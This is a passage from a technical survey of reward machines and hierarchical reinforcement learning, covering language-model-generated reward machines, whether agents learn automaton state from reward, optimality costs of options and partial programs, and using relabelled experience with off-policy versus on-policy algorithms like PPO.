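To learn a machine, an agent must first succeed at the task, or at least fail in ways it can learn from, without any structure to help it. A language model may be able to supply some of that structure in advance, such as the fact that a key opens a door. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the whole reward machine from a description and a picture of the task.

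One model, the generator, proposes a machine with as few states as possible and with rewards for progress. Another, the critic, checks it for missing events, unreachable states, formatting errors and rewards that an agent could exploit. The generator revises the machine over several rounds, and a person can take the critic's place in any of them. The models then write and check a short Python function for each event. For a MiniGrid task in which the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, they produced this machine:

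| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | has the key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁ | a door is open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₁ | no longer has the key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₂ | at the goal | u₃ | 1 |

The function for the second event scans the whole grid for an open door. Generated code like this works because it can read all of the simulator's internal variables, and a robot in a real building would not have that access.

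Each machine state also has an instruction in plain English, such as "pick up a blue key". A language model turns the instruction into a vector, called an embedding, which the policy receives along with its observation. Instructions with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so what the agent learns about blue keys can help it with red ones. Ordinary state numbers don't help in this way, because u₁ in one machine is unrelated to u₁ in another. The agent's reward is the sum of the environment's reward and the machine's.

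### Results with generated machines

Creus Castanver and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to write the machines for every environment except XLand-MiniGrid, for which they used smaller open models. All results are averages over three random seeds.

| Environment | Learning algorithm | With the generated machine | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, three hard tasks | DQN | near-perfect reward on all three | no progress |
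| Craftium, mining a diamond | PPO | completed the whole sequence consistently | minimal progress |
| Meta-World, robot arm | SAC | higher success rates on most tasks | lower success rates |
| XLand-MiniGrid, ten tasks at once | Rainbow DQN | kept up high performance | failed as tasks were added |

The hard MiniGrid tasks involve several keys, doors or obstacles. A curiosity bonus didn't help DQN on these tasks, and a language model that chose the actions also failed. In Craftium, a 3D world like Minecraft, the agent has to collect wood, stone and iron before it can mine a diamond, and it gets a reward only for the diamond. The generator produced this order without human help.

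People did help on other tasks. On one MiniGrid task, the generator's output didn't account for the agent dropping the key. On another, a person advised adding intermediate rewards. In Meta-World, the original rewards led the arm to grasp objects without moving them, so a person changed the values.

The agents without a machine also had no subgoal rewards or event detectors, so most of these comparisons can't show which part of ARM-FM helped. The test with ten XLand-MiniGrid tasks does separate the embeddings from the machine's rewards. Agents with only the embeddings learned little as the number of tasks grew. Agents with only the rewards learned several tasks but struggled because they couldn't tell which subgoal was active. Only agents with both did well on all ten. In another demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks completed a third that combined familiar subgoals, with a newly generated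 machine and no further training.

None of the tests compared a generated reward machine with one written by an expert. Creus Castanver and colleagues had several open models write machines for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, and larger models made fewer mistakes. But another language model graded the machines, and nobody corrected them by hand.

### Do the generated rewards preserve the best policy?

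Creus Castanver and colleagues state that an optimal policy for a generated machine is also optimal for the original task if no loop through the machine earns a positive total reward and the final reward is greater than everything the agent can collect without finishing. They say that all their machines meet these conditions and that the subgoal rewards then act as potential-based shaping.

The conditions aren't sufficient when the agent discounts its rewards. Potential-based shaping would take the bonuses back by the end of the episode. In the key-and-door machine, the agent keeps the 0.2 and the 0.3, so it gains by earning them early. Suppose there are two keys that fit the door, and γ = 0.99 as in the MiniGrid experiments. The near key is two steps away but slightly off the best route:

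| | Near key | Far key |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the key | 2 | 14 |
| Steps to open the door | 17 | 16 |
| Steps to the goal | 19 | 18 |
| Return in the original task | 0.835 | 0.843 |
| Return with the machine's rewards added | 2.122 | 2.119 |

The far key is better in the original task, but the agent with the machine prefers the near one. It loses only one step, a small loss in tasks where agents without a machine learned nothing.

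Two of the published machines don't meet the conditions either. In the diamond task, the rewards for wood, stone and iron add up to 1.5, while the machine gives 1.25 for the diamond. This is probably harmless, because the agent can collect each subgoal reward only once and must pass through all three stages anyway.

The Meta-World machine has a more serious flaw. It gives the agent 0.2 when the gripper comes near the object and 0.4 for grasping it, but takes away only 0.4 for dropping it. After a drop, the machine returns to its first state while the gripper is still near the object, so the agent earns another 0.2. Completing the task directly earns 2.9 from the machine, while grasping and dropping the object 15 times earns 3.0 before discounting. Whether repeating this loop is worthwhile depends on how fast the arm can do it. The higher success rates suggest that most agents did not settle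 on the loop. A penalty of 0.6 for dropping the object would remove the gain, but neither the critic nor the person who adjusted the rewards made that change.

### Reading events from images

*RM-VLM* removes the need for access to the simulator's variables. A language model writes the propositions and the reward machines, and a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, identifies which propositions are true in each image. The same open model, Gemma-4-31B, does both.

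The researchers tested the language model's ability to write machines separately. They gave it descriptions of 12 tasks, such as visiting six objects in a certain order of colours, and had it write a machine for each task ten times. Of the 120 machines, 114 were equivalent to an expert's and six were malformed. When the researchers also gave the model the expert's propositions, all 120 were correct.

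For the main experiments, however, they trained the policies with the experts' machines. The results therefore show how well a vision-language model can detect events for a correct machine, and the full process from a sentence to a trained policy remains untested. The agents learned from a fixed set of recorded episodes with implicit Q-learning, an off-policy method, on five seeds. These are some of the success rates, next to the best result from three methods without a machine:

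| Task | Best without a machine | *RM-VLM* |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: red, green and blue triangles in order | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Grid: all six objects, ordered by colour | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Robot arm: open a drawer and a window | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Robot arm: put a cube in a drawer | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| 3D rooms: pick up three boxes in order | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 3D rooms: pick up a ball, a box and another ball | 0.44 | 0.93 |

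Two of the three other methods used the same kind of model to judge the whole task, either by estimating progress or by deciding whether the agent had succeeded. A smaller test shows why this is difficult. When the model estimated progress on "reach a triangle, then a circle" from single images in shuffled order, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.54 with the images' true order. The correlation rose to 0.99 when the researchers split each episode at the moment the agent reached the triangle and had the model estimate progress on each part separately. Splitting the episode supplied the history that a reward machine would otherwise track.

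### Can an agent find the automaton unaided?

If a neural network with memory could discover the task's structure from reward alone, nobody would have to write or generate that structure. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tested this with automata that the agent could influence but not see. In each episode, a sequence of symbols moves an automaton from state to state. About half the symbols are random, and the agent chooses the rest. It sees every symbol and gets a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

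In the simplest example, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the agent wins if the number of 1s is even. An agent that tracks whether the count is even can always win when it chooses the last symbol, and otherwise wins half the time, so the best possible success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play wins half the time, which is 0.67 of the best rate. Allchin reports all scores as a fraction of the optimum.

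Allchin tested whether an agent had learned the automaton's state by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the state from the policy network's internal activity. The recurrent network always predicted the state correctly when trained directly to do so, even on sequences four times as long as those in training, so any failure to learn the state was a failure to learn it from the reward.

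A basic actor-critic method, A2C, scored 0.66 on the even-or-odd task, no better than random play, and the probe did not detect the state. Five times as much training raised A2C's score from 0.51 to 0.95 on a task about divisibility by 3 but made no difference on even-or-odd. PPO scored about 0.8 on even-or-odd and 0.94 on divisibility by 3, but only 0.46 on divisibility by 11. Potential-based shaping calculated from the automaton's exact values made the state readable on both even-or-odd and divisibility by 3, but this requires knowing the automaton.

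The difficulty depends partly on whether the automaton is a permutation automaton, which anyone can check before training. In a permutation automaton, no symbol leads from two different states to the same one, so the agent can never safely forget anything. In the even-or-odd task, a single later random symbol also makes both outcomes equally likely, whatever the agent chose earlier, so the reward carries almost no information about early choices.

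Allchin trained PPO agents on 153 new random automata with three to seven states, using five seeds for each:

| | Permutation automata | Other automata |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 103 | 50 |
| State not learned | 86 | 20 |
| State learned, but low reward | 8 | 13 |
| Solved | 9 | 17 |

The agents rarely did well without learning an automaton's state. Of the 106 automata whose state they failed to learn, they scored 0.85 or more on only two.

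The coffee errand is not a permutation automaton, because finding coffee leads to u₁ from either state. Allchin also extracted automata from records of seven real processes, including loan applications and building permits, and none was a permutation automaton. PPO learned all seven. Many practical tasks may therefore belong to the easier group, but the agents failed to learn the state of 20 of the 50 random automata in that group.

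A preliminary test with language models gave similar results. Allchin used Qwen2.5 models from 2024, without letting them write out their reasoning. On the divisibility tasks, fine-tuned models recovered about half of the state information in sequences of 8 symbols, but at most a quarter in sequences of 24. In five of six reinforcement learning runs on divisibility by 7, the score came close to the best possible and then fell.

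## Whether added structure rules out the best behaviour

Agents often fail to find a task's structure from reward alone, so a designer has good reason to supply it. But the designer's structure may be wrong, or so strict that the agent can't learn the best behaviour. This risk arises differently in partial programs, options and reward machines.

Suppose the building has two coffee machines. The near one is 3 steps from the robot but 9 from the office. The far one is 5 steps from both. The errand takes 12 steps with the near machine and 10 with the far one. With a reward of 1 for delivery and γ = 0.9, the returns are 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31 and 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, so the robot should use the far machine.

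### Three kinds of optimality

A globally optimal policy has the highest return of any policy, 0.39 here. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 1999) defines the two weaker properties that HAMs and MAXQ aim for. A hierarchically optimal policy is the best policy the designer's program allows. In a recursively optimal policy, each subroutine does its own job as well as possible, given the policies of the subroutines it calls.

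How much each costs depends on the program:

| Program | Hierarchically optimal | Recursively optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Get coffee, then go to the office | far machine, 0.39 | near machine, 0.31 |
| Go to the near machine, then to the office | near machine, 0.31 | near machine, 0.31 |

The looser program allows the best route, and an agent using HAMQ-learning would find it. A recursively optimal agent misses it because its coffee subroutine finishes soonest at the near machine. The stricter program excludes the best route, so no learning method can find it.

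Dietterich accepted the weaker property because it lets an agent solve each subtask without knowing what the subtask is for, which makes the solution easier to reuse. A robot can learn the quickest route to the coffee once and use it for every office, even though the best route for the whole errand depends on which office comes next.

### The price of short-sighted options

HRM, which turns each reward machine transition into an option, has the same weakness. With a bonus of 1 for reaching coffee, the nearer coffee machine is worth 0.9² = 0.81 to the coffee option and the farther one 0.9⁴ = 0.66. The selector can't correct this, because both coffee machines cause the same transition from u₀ to u₁ and so share one option. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe this on their office map, where HRM goes to the closest coffee station and takes a longer route overall. This is why HRM fell short of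 the optimum in the office world.

The loss was larger when a simulated running robot had to go back and forth between two points. By the end of training, CRM completed about nine laps per episode and HRM about six. CRM learned to slow down before each turn, while HRM ran to each point at full speed and overshot it. Toro Icarte and colleagues then designed a task to suit HRM, in which the robot ran past four markers to a fifth and was rewarded only at the end. Reaching each marker quickly was nearly the best way to reach the last one. HRM did best, finishing in under 90 steps, while CRM finished in 120 in some runs but was unreliable.

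In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) found that HRM again settled on suboptimal policies in a harder office task, delivering coffee to several offices in any order. In another grid, where the agent carried boxes to a station one at a time, HRM learned fastest with two boxes but failed with eight.

### Making each part serve the whole task

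As in MAXQ, a designer can give each option a bonus that reflects what comes next. In the coffee errand, a bonus of 0.39 at the near machine and 0.59 at the far one would work, because it would make the option's returns 0.81 × 0.39 = 0.31 and 0.66 × 0.59 = 0.39, the same as for the whole errand. But to choose these numbers, the designer has to know how far each machine is from the office. Dietterich discusses an earlier method that starts with guesses and corrects them, but it has to solve the whole problem again after each correction, which can take as long as learning without subroutines. In practice, Dietterich gave 0 for good endings and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for bad ones, which would not distinguish between the two coffee machines.

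Levina and colleagues calculate the bonus from the length of the whole episode. Their algorithm, QCoRM, stores the length of the shortest episode so far and how long each subtask took in it. If no step has a negative reward, completing a subtask earns 1 when the agent matches this record and γ^(d+1) otherwise. Here d is either the number of extra steps in the whole episode or the number of steps by which the subtask was quicker than in the record, whichever is larger.

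Suppose the record is the 10-step route, which reaches the coffee after 5 steps. A robot that uses the near machine takes 2 more steps overall but reaches the coffee 2 steps sooner, so d = 2 and its bonus is 0.9³ = 0.73. From the start, the near machine is now worth 0.81 × 0.73 = 0.59 and the far one is still worth 0.66, so the option chooses the far one.

Levina and colleagues proved that tabular QCoRM preserves global optimality. In the water world, it learned faster than CRM, while a version with a fixed bonus for each subtask settled on suboptimal policies. The agent still has to find the shorter episode by exploring, and until it does, the 12-step route remains the shortest on record and earns the full bonus. All the experiments used a fixed starting position, which makes episode lengths easy to compare. A robot that starts in different places would need a separate record for each.

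Committing to an option can also be costly in itself. If a robot slips and ends up closer to another exit, it may do better to change its plan, but an agent that runs every option to its end can't. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separated this loss into two parts. In their gridworld, every step has a reward of −1, and the returns depend on how the agent trains its choice of options and how it later uses them:

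| | Used with each option run to its end | Used with a new choice at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to run each option to its end | −12 | −11 |
| Trained to choose again at every step | −14 | −8 |

An agent that scores −12 saves one step on average if it merely begins to reconsider its choice of option at every step. Retraining it for this way of acting saves three more. In a two-level hierarchy, an agent whose choices were optimal when it had to finish each option never does worse by reconsidering them. In deeper hierarchies it can do worse, because the lower levels may be optimising different rewards. Reconsidering would not help HRM with the coffee errand, since its only option for fetching coffee always heads for the near machine.

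*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) gives general conditions under which separately learned options combine into a near-optimal policy. The designer divides the environment into regions and supplies a simplified model of how the agent can move between them. Each move in the model must correspond to an option that makes that move in the environment with about the same probability and speed. How quickly the agent can leave a region depends on where it entered, so the model also records the previous region. For the coffee errand, the designer should put the two machines in different regions because one is much closer to the office.

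### The robot that waited in the mail room

Andre and Russell wrote their Deliver–Patrol program on the assumption that the robot should patrol whenever there was no mail to deliver. But the rewards they had set penalised late mail so heavily that the best behaviour was to wait in the mail room. The program had no instruction to wait. To patrol, it called a navigation routine with a destination and left the agent to choose the route. The agents learned to make choices that kept the robot in the mail room until new mail interrupted the patrol.

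This was optimal, but the designers had not expected it. When they changed the program to prevent waiting, the agents used the navigation routine as intended and learned a suboptimal policy.

The episode shows how program structure and subgoals constrain an agent differently. The program determined which routine ran and which choices were open, but the agent received no reward for arriving at a destination, so it could use the routine for something else if that earned more. A separate reward for arriving would have given the agent a reason to go there, and "navigate" would have kept its meaning. Andre and Russell concluded that structure may give an agent more flexibility than subgoals do, but with surprising results. They suggested that designers look at what an agent has learned and then adjust the program.

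The change was a mistake if the owners of the building only wanted their mail on time. If they also wanted the rooms patrolled, the reward for patrolling was too low, and the stricter program made up for it.

### The best policy for the wrong reward

Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that reward machines avoid the trade-off between speed and optimality. A hierarchy of subroutines or options may exclude the best policy, whereas a reward machine divides the task into stages but leaves every action available. Tabular CRM is therefore still guaranteed to learn an optimal policy, and it would learn to use the far coffee machine. HRM uses the same reward machine but loses this guarantee because it turns the stages into options.

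However, the guarantee covers only the reward the designer wrote. Suppose the designer forgets about decorations, and a shortcut over one cuts the errand from 10 steps to 8. The shortcut has a return of 0.9⁷ = 0.48, so the optimal policy breaks the decoration every time, and CRM only helps the agent learn to do so sooner. The reward machine has no formal error that a compiler could detect. Toro Icarte and colleagues concede that reward machines in general don't solve this problem, although they may make it easier to describe behaviour that extends over time. The machine that a language model wrote for a robot arm has this kind of flaw, because it rewarded the arm for repeatedly grasping and dropping an object.

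Restrictions that can rule out the best policy when the reward is correct can also protect people when the reward is wrong, by ruling out a harmful policy that scores best under it. For example, a partial program that never lets the robot step on a decoration prevents the damage even if the reward doesn't penalize it.

### Agents with wrong or incomplete advice

People who describe a task often leave something out. In *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*, Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) tested incomplete descriptions with a household robot that has to get through a locked door. Their imaginary user knows that the robot needs a key but not that only one of the keys fits. In another version, the user also forgets that the robot has to recharge on the way.

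An agent that learned one skill for each subgoal failed in both versions. It picked up the nearest key, which was the wrong one, or opened the door with an empty battery. Another agent tried to follow the user's plan exactly and failed because the door closed behind the robot, whereas in the plan it stayed open.

The method that Guan and colleagues propose learns several skills for each subgoal and rewards them for ending in different situations. A skill z that ends in state s gets

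1 + α log p(z | s)

where p(z | s) is the probability that an arrival in s came from skill z. Suppose two skills for fetching coffee both use the near machine equally often, and α = 0.5. Each gets 1 + 0.5 log 0.5 = 0.65, which is worth 0.81 × 0.65 = 0.53 at the start. If one of them switches to the far machine, it gets the full 1, worth 0.66. A higher-level learner, which gets a reward only for the whole task, can then find out which skill is better.

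This method succeeded in most attempts in the household, in a crafting game and in a platform game, over ten runs each. All the other methods failed, including one that used the subgoals only for potential-based shaping. However, the agent has to learn several skills where one might have been enough. The user's description must also allow the order in which at least one successful route reaches the subgoals.

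*Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) lets a person give advice about an unknown reward machine, in the form of an automaton that accepts the event sequences that might earn a positive reward. Its algorithm, AdvisoRL, works like JIRP but considers only reward machines that agree with the advice. If the agent earns a positive reward that the advice ruled out, the algorithm discards the advice and infers a new machine.

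In one test, the agent had to visit b, d, b again and then g in an office grid. These are medians over 30 runs:

| Advice | Training steps to an optimal policy | Time spent inferring machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 454,500 | 149 seconds |
| b | 307,500 | 13.9 seconds |
| b, then d | 189,000 | 1.7 seconds |
| b, d, then b | 144,000 | 0.7 seconds |
| b, d, b, then g | 142,500 | 0.5 seconds |

Incomplete advice gave much of the benefit of complete advice. Neider and colleagues also tested incorrect advice, and report that the agent quickly discarded it and still reached an optimal policy. In theory, the agent always reaches an optimal policy eventually if episodes are long enough.

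AdvisoRL can correct mistakes because the environment supplies the true reward. When a designer's reward machine is the only source of reward, the agent's experience can't reveal a mistake in it, so a person has to notice. The same is true of a partial program that excludes the best policy, because the agent can never try that policy.

The learning algorithm RARL starts from the designer's simplified model and lowers the model's rewards where they turn out to be too optimistic. Cipollone and colleagues, who developed it, proved that RARL finds a near-optimal policy with a polynomial number of samples and tolerates some inaccuracy in the model. But it can't change how the designer divided the environment into regions, so it can't correct mistakes in that division.

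### When is a restriction worth its cost?

A restricted agent can be the better choice even if its final policy is worse. Suppose it earns nothing for the first 1,000 episodes of training and 0.31 per episode after that, while an unrestricted agent earns nothing for the first 5,000 and 0.39 per episode after that. The unrestricted agent's total reward catches up only after 20,500 episodes, so the restriction is worth having for a robot that will do the task 10,000 times but not for one that will do it 100,000 times.

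Few published comparisons can show where this point lies in practice. In Parr and Russell's maze, only the restricted agent had any knowledge of how to get around, so the result combines the benefit of that knowledge with the effect of the restriction. A better experiment would give two agents the same knowledge of the task's stages, one as a partial program or a set of options and the other as a reward machine with CRM, which leaves every action open. HRM's early lead over CRM in the office world comes from a comparison of this kind, but on only one map.

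The experiment should then separately vary how close the options can come to the best policy and how much they shorten the journey between distant states. Cipollone and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work which found that both affect whether options help or harm learning. An experimenter could control the first by moving the far coffee machine towards or away from the office, and the second by enlarging the building. The measure should be the total reward from the first episode onwards, since a score at the end of training leaves out the reward the faster learner earned earlier.

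The people who write the programs for the experiment should not know the best policy in advance. If they do, their choice of restriction also determines how much reward the agent loses. Andre and Russell guessed wrongly what the best behaviour in Deliver–Patrol was, but their first program happened to allow it. With programs from many designers, the experiment could measure how often a wrong guess rules out the best behaviour and how much reward is lost when it does.

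## Moving between off-policy and on-policy learning algorithms

Nearly all the evidence for CRM comes from Q-learning and related off-policy algorithms such as DQN and DDPG. Many researchers train with PPO instead, often because it works well with many parallel copies of a simulator, which is why Creus Castanyer and colleagues chose it for Craftium. A designer who switches to PPO can keep the reward machine but loses CRM, the simplest way of learning faster from it. Switching from PPO to an off-policy method can also cause trouble if the agent is still learning to detect events.

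### Why relabelled steps suit Q-learning

When CRM relabels a real step for machine state ū, the entry Q(s, ū, a) should approach the average

Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r̄ + γ max Q(s′, ū′, a′) ]

where r̄ and ū′ are the reward and next state that the machine would have given from ū. The agent's policy appears nowhere in this expression. How often the agent tries action a affects how soon the entry becomes accurate, but not the value it should have. Since relabelling leaves the probability of s′ unchanged, a relabelled step is as good as a real one. Bester and colleagues use the same argument for machines with counters.

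DDPG and SAC can also learn from relabelled steps, even though they train an explicit policy, because their critics estimate the value of a given action. SARSA needs a small change because its target uses the agent's next action, which the agent chose for the real machine state u′. For a relabelled step, it has to draw a new action from the policy at (s′, ū′). Versions of DQN that add up several real rewards before looking up a Q-value have a similar problem, because the agent chose the second and later actions for the original machine state.

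### What PPO needs from its data

PPO compares the policy it is training with the one that gathered the data. In the cross-product, the ratio for one step is

ρ = π_new(a | s, u) / π_old(a | s, u)

and PPO maximises the average over all steps of

min [ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ]

Here A is the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) sets ε to 0.4. Suppose an action has an advantage of 2 and the old policy chose it with probability 0.5. Raising this probability to 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.2 and an objective of 2.4. Above 0.7, the ratio exceeds 1.4 but the objective stays at 2.8, so there is no incentive to raise the probability further with this data.

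The average only makes sense if the actions come from the old policy in the state (s, u). Suppose the robot is at (4, 6), with the coffee one cell to the left and the office two cells down. It behaves quite differently with and without coffee:

| Action | Probability without coffee | Probability with coffee | Return with coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.729 |
| down | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
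| up | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.729 |
| right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.729 |

The returns assume that γ = 0.9 and that the robot takes the shortest route after this move. For a robot with coffee, the critic should estimate 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.729 = 0.849. If it learns from relabelled steps that the robot took without coffee, it estimates 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.729 = 0.763. Each step is realistic, but the mixture of actions is wrong, so the advantage of moving down appears to be 0.137 instead of 0.051.

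In practice the error is usually larger, because PPO normally estimates advantages from the rewards of many steps. In a relabelled trajectory, a robot that already has coffee walks to the coffee machine, so the trajectory's return is a poor estimate of how well the policy for carrying coffee would have done.

### The weight that would correct the mismatch

The standard correction is importance weighting, which counts each action more or less heavily according to how likely the right policy was to choose it. For any quantity f(a),

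Σ π(a | s, ū) f(a) = Σ π(a | s, u) × [ π(a | s, ū) / π(a | s, u) ] × f(a)

The fraction in brackets is the weight w. In the example, it is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for moving down, 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17 for moving left, and 1 for the other two moves. With these weights, the critic's estimate is again 0.849.

For a whole trajectory, the probability is a product of the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. The environment's part is the same in both cases and cancels, which leaves

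W = w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ

If every ratio is 1.5, the product is 7.6 after 5 steps, 58 after 10 and 3,325 after 20. Other trajectories have ratios below 1, and their weights shrink towards 0 just as quickly, so a few trajectories dominate the average.

Suppose the weight at each step is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. After 20 steps, the average product is still 1, but a typical product is about 0.06 and the average of its square is 1.25²⁰ ≈ 87. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 such trajectories are about as informative as 12 ordinary ones. At 50 steps, matching one ordinary trajectory takes about 70,000 weighted ones. If the robot never moves down without coffee, no weight can make up for the missing experience.

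PPO's clipping doesn't solve the problem. If the programmer divides by the probability with which the agent actually chose the action, the ratio starts at 3.5 for moving down and 0.17 for moving left. Moving down has a positive advantage and moving left a negative one, so the clipped objective is flat in both cases and the step has no effect on the policy. If the programmer instead uses ū in both the numerator and the denominator, the ratio starts at 1, and PPO treats the step as ordinary data without correcting the wrong mixture of actions.

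The PPO variants that reuse old trajectories face a milder version of this problem, because a policy usually changes only a little between training rounds, while the policies for two stages of a task can be nearly opposite.

### Counterfactual trajectories with PPO

Voloshin and colleagues nevertheless trained PPO on relabelled experience, which often helped. They translated their tasks from LTL formulas into automata. Their method works much like CRM for Q-learning, but for PPO it relabels whole trajectories, because PPO needs the rewards that follow each action. The method can freely choose only the first automaton state in a trajectory, since the events of the episode then determine the later ones.

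Some of these automata also have jumps, which the agent can choose to make. For the task "from some point on, stay in the yellow region", the agent jumps when it judges that it can stay there from now on. The method adds a copy of the trajectory for each moment when the agent could have jumped.

Voloshin and colleagues tested PPO on three tasks with ten random seeds each. In the first, an agent moving on a plane had to stay in a yellow region. In the second, it had to alternate between yellow and red regions while avoiding a blue one. In the third, a simulated car had to keep driving round a circular track. Relabelling clearly sped up learning in both tasks on the plane but not in the car task. It also helped in all four tests with Q-learning.

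The paper calls the extra trajectories off-policy. It adjusts PPO's ratio for the probability of jumping, but describes no correction for actions that the agent chose in a different automaton state. One reason the method could still work is that the agents acted very randomly at first. They drew each action from a normal distribution whose spread shrank during training. If the average actions in two automaton states differ by 1 and the standard deviation is σ, the median weight for a single step is e^(−1/(2σ²)):

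| σ | Median weight | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.86 | start of both tasks on the plane |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | start of the car task |
| 0.3 | 0.004 | lower limit for staying in yellow and for the car |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻²² | lower limit for alternating between regions |

Early in the tasks on the plane, an agent behaved much the same in every automaton state, so the relabelled data was close to on-policy. The car started with far less randomness, and its episodes lasted 500 steps, compared with 20 and 50 on the plane. These differences may partly explain why relabelling didn't help with the car, although the car task differed in other ways too.

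Voloshin and colleagues also mention a 2020 method by Wang, Li, Smith and Liu that stays on-policy by starting some episodes in a different automaton state. In the coffee errand, the robot would begin in u₁, as if it already had coffee, and choose its actions accordingly. PPO can use this data without importance weights, but every extra episode requires real steps in the environment.

### What PPO can still use

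PPO can take the machine state as an extra input like any other learner, because the cross-product is an ordinary MDP. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues give this as the reason their framework supports any standard method. In experiments by Varricchione and colleagues, PPO agents that saw the machine state and the top of the stack succeeded where recurrent PPO failed.

PPO has an advantage when the agent is unsure of the machine state. An earlier version of the method by Parac and colleagues stored action values in a table, so it had to round the agent's belief about the machine state to a limited number of cases. The 2026 version gives the exact probabilities to a neural network trained with PPO. It can also handle continuous environments and collect experience from several simulators in parallel.

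Potential-based shaping works with PPO too, since the proof that it preserves the best policy doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. But it has less effect than one might expect. With shaping, a one-step estimate of the advantage is

r + γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) + γV′(s′, u′) − V′(s, u)

where V′ is the critic's estimate of the shaped return. Shaping lowers the true value of every state by its potential, so an accurate critic has V′ = V − Φ. The potentials then cancel and leave r + γV(s′, u′) − V(s, u), the same estimate as without shaping. Shaping therefore changes PPO's updates mainly while the critic is still inaccurate.

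With shaping, an untrained critic that outputs 0 everywhere gives the same first updates as an unshaped critic that starts at Φ. In the coffee errand, Toro Icarte and colleagues would use potentials of −0.9 and −1, although no state has a true value below 0. To a PPO agent with such a critic, breaking a decoration first looks like a gain of 0.9. With potentials of 0.9 and 1, it would first look like a loss of 0.9, and the guarantee would still hold. A designer who uses PPO therefore has good reason to try the positive potentials.

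HRM loses more because it trains every option on every step, which requires off-policy learning. With PPO, each option could learn only from steps taken while it was running, so the agent would still have shorter subtasks but would learn them more slowly.

### When the agent is still learning to detect events

Off-policy learning has had the advantage so far, but this changes when the agent knows the reward machine and has to learn what its events look like. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) covers such agents in a small grid modelled on Minecraft. In one task, the agent has to visit a pickaxe and a gem in either order and then a door, without stepping on lava. It knows this rule but can't yet recognise any of the objects.

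A neural network, the detector, estimates the probability of each event from the agent's observation. These probabilities go to the automaton, a fixed layer of matrix calculations that turns them into a belief about the current machine state and a predicted reward. The detector learns from the difference between the predicted and real rewards. Meanwhile, the policy learns from the observation and the current belief.

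In the coffee errand, suppose a poor detector gives "coffee" a probability of only 0.1 when the robot reaches the coffee machine. The agent's belief is then 0.9 for u₀ and 0.1 for u₁. The robot walks to the office and gets a reward of 1. Later the detector improves and would give "coffee" a probability of 0.95, but an off-policy agent still has the old belief in its replay buffer. It keeps training on an experience in which, according to that belief, the robot very likely had no coffee but still earned the reward. This encourages the agent to skip the coffee.

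Umili and colleagues point out that on-policy methods largely avoid this, because they collect new data with the latest detector and discard the data after using it. The programmer only has to avoid updating the detector between those two steps. A replay buffer can keep data for much longer. In one experiment by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, the buffer held a million of the five million training steps, which did no harm because their detectors were fixed code.

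Umili and colleagues give a similar warning about CRM. CRM takes the next position from a real step and calculates only the reward and the next machine state, although they describe it as generating experience from a model of the environment. A bad detector introduces errors into both calculations. If the detector fails to recognize the office, CRM creates an experience in which a robot with coffee arrives there and receives no reward.

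An off-policy agent could store whole episodes and recompute its beliefs after each change to the detector. This takes a lot of computation, since each belief depends on everything earlier in the episode. With CRM, the agent can correct outdated labels with less computation. CRM creates an experience for every machine state, so the correction doesn't depend on which state the agent was in. The buffer can store just the real steps, and the agent can run the current detector on each step it samples. The current detector's mistakes would remain. The policy would also train only on definite machine states, so it might handle uncertain beliefs badly.

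Umili and colleagues leave off-policy versions to future work. All their reinforcement learning agents used A2C, so their experiments show how well an on-policy agent can learn a detector but don't test the argument about replay buffers. They compared their agents with agents that had a perfect detector and with recurrent networks that had no description of the task, over ten runs in each setting. The agents observed either their coordinates or a 64 by 64 pixel image.

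When the reward rose with each stage of the task, agents with a perfect detector reached the maximum score of 100. Agents that learned the detector came close, especially when they observed coordinates, and the recurrent networks scored lower. When only the end of the task earned a positive reward, every method did worse. On tasks without forbidden objects, even agents with a perfect detector reached only about 70 to 80 before declining. On tasks with forbidden objects, agents with either kind of detector learned to avoid those objects but not to finish the task.

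This is partly because a single reward at the end gives little information about earlier events. If the agent has to visit a pickaxe, lava and a door in any order, success shows only that the last object was one of the three. Rewarding each stage therefore helps the detector as well as the policy.

### Partial programs with policy gradients

Like HAMQ-learning, an actor-critic method can keep running totals of the reward R and the discount B since the last choice point. The program determines the agent's actions between choice points, so the policy only needs a probability π(c | s, m) for each choice c, and PPO computes its ratios from these probabilities.

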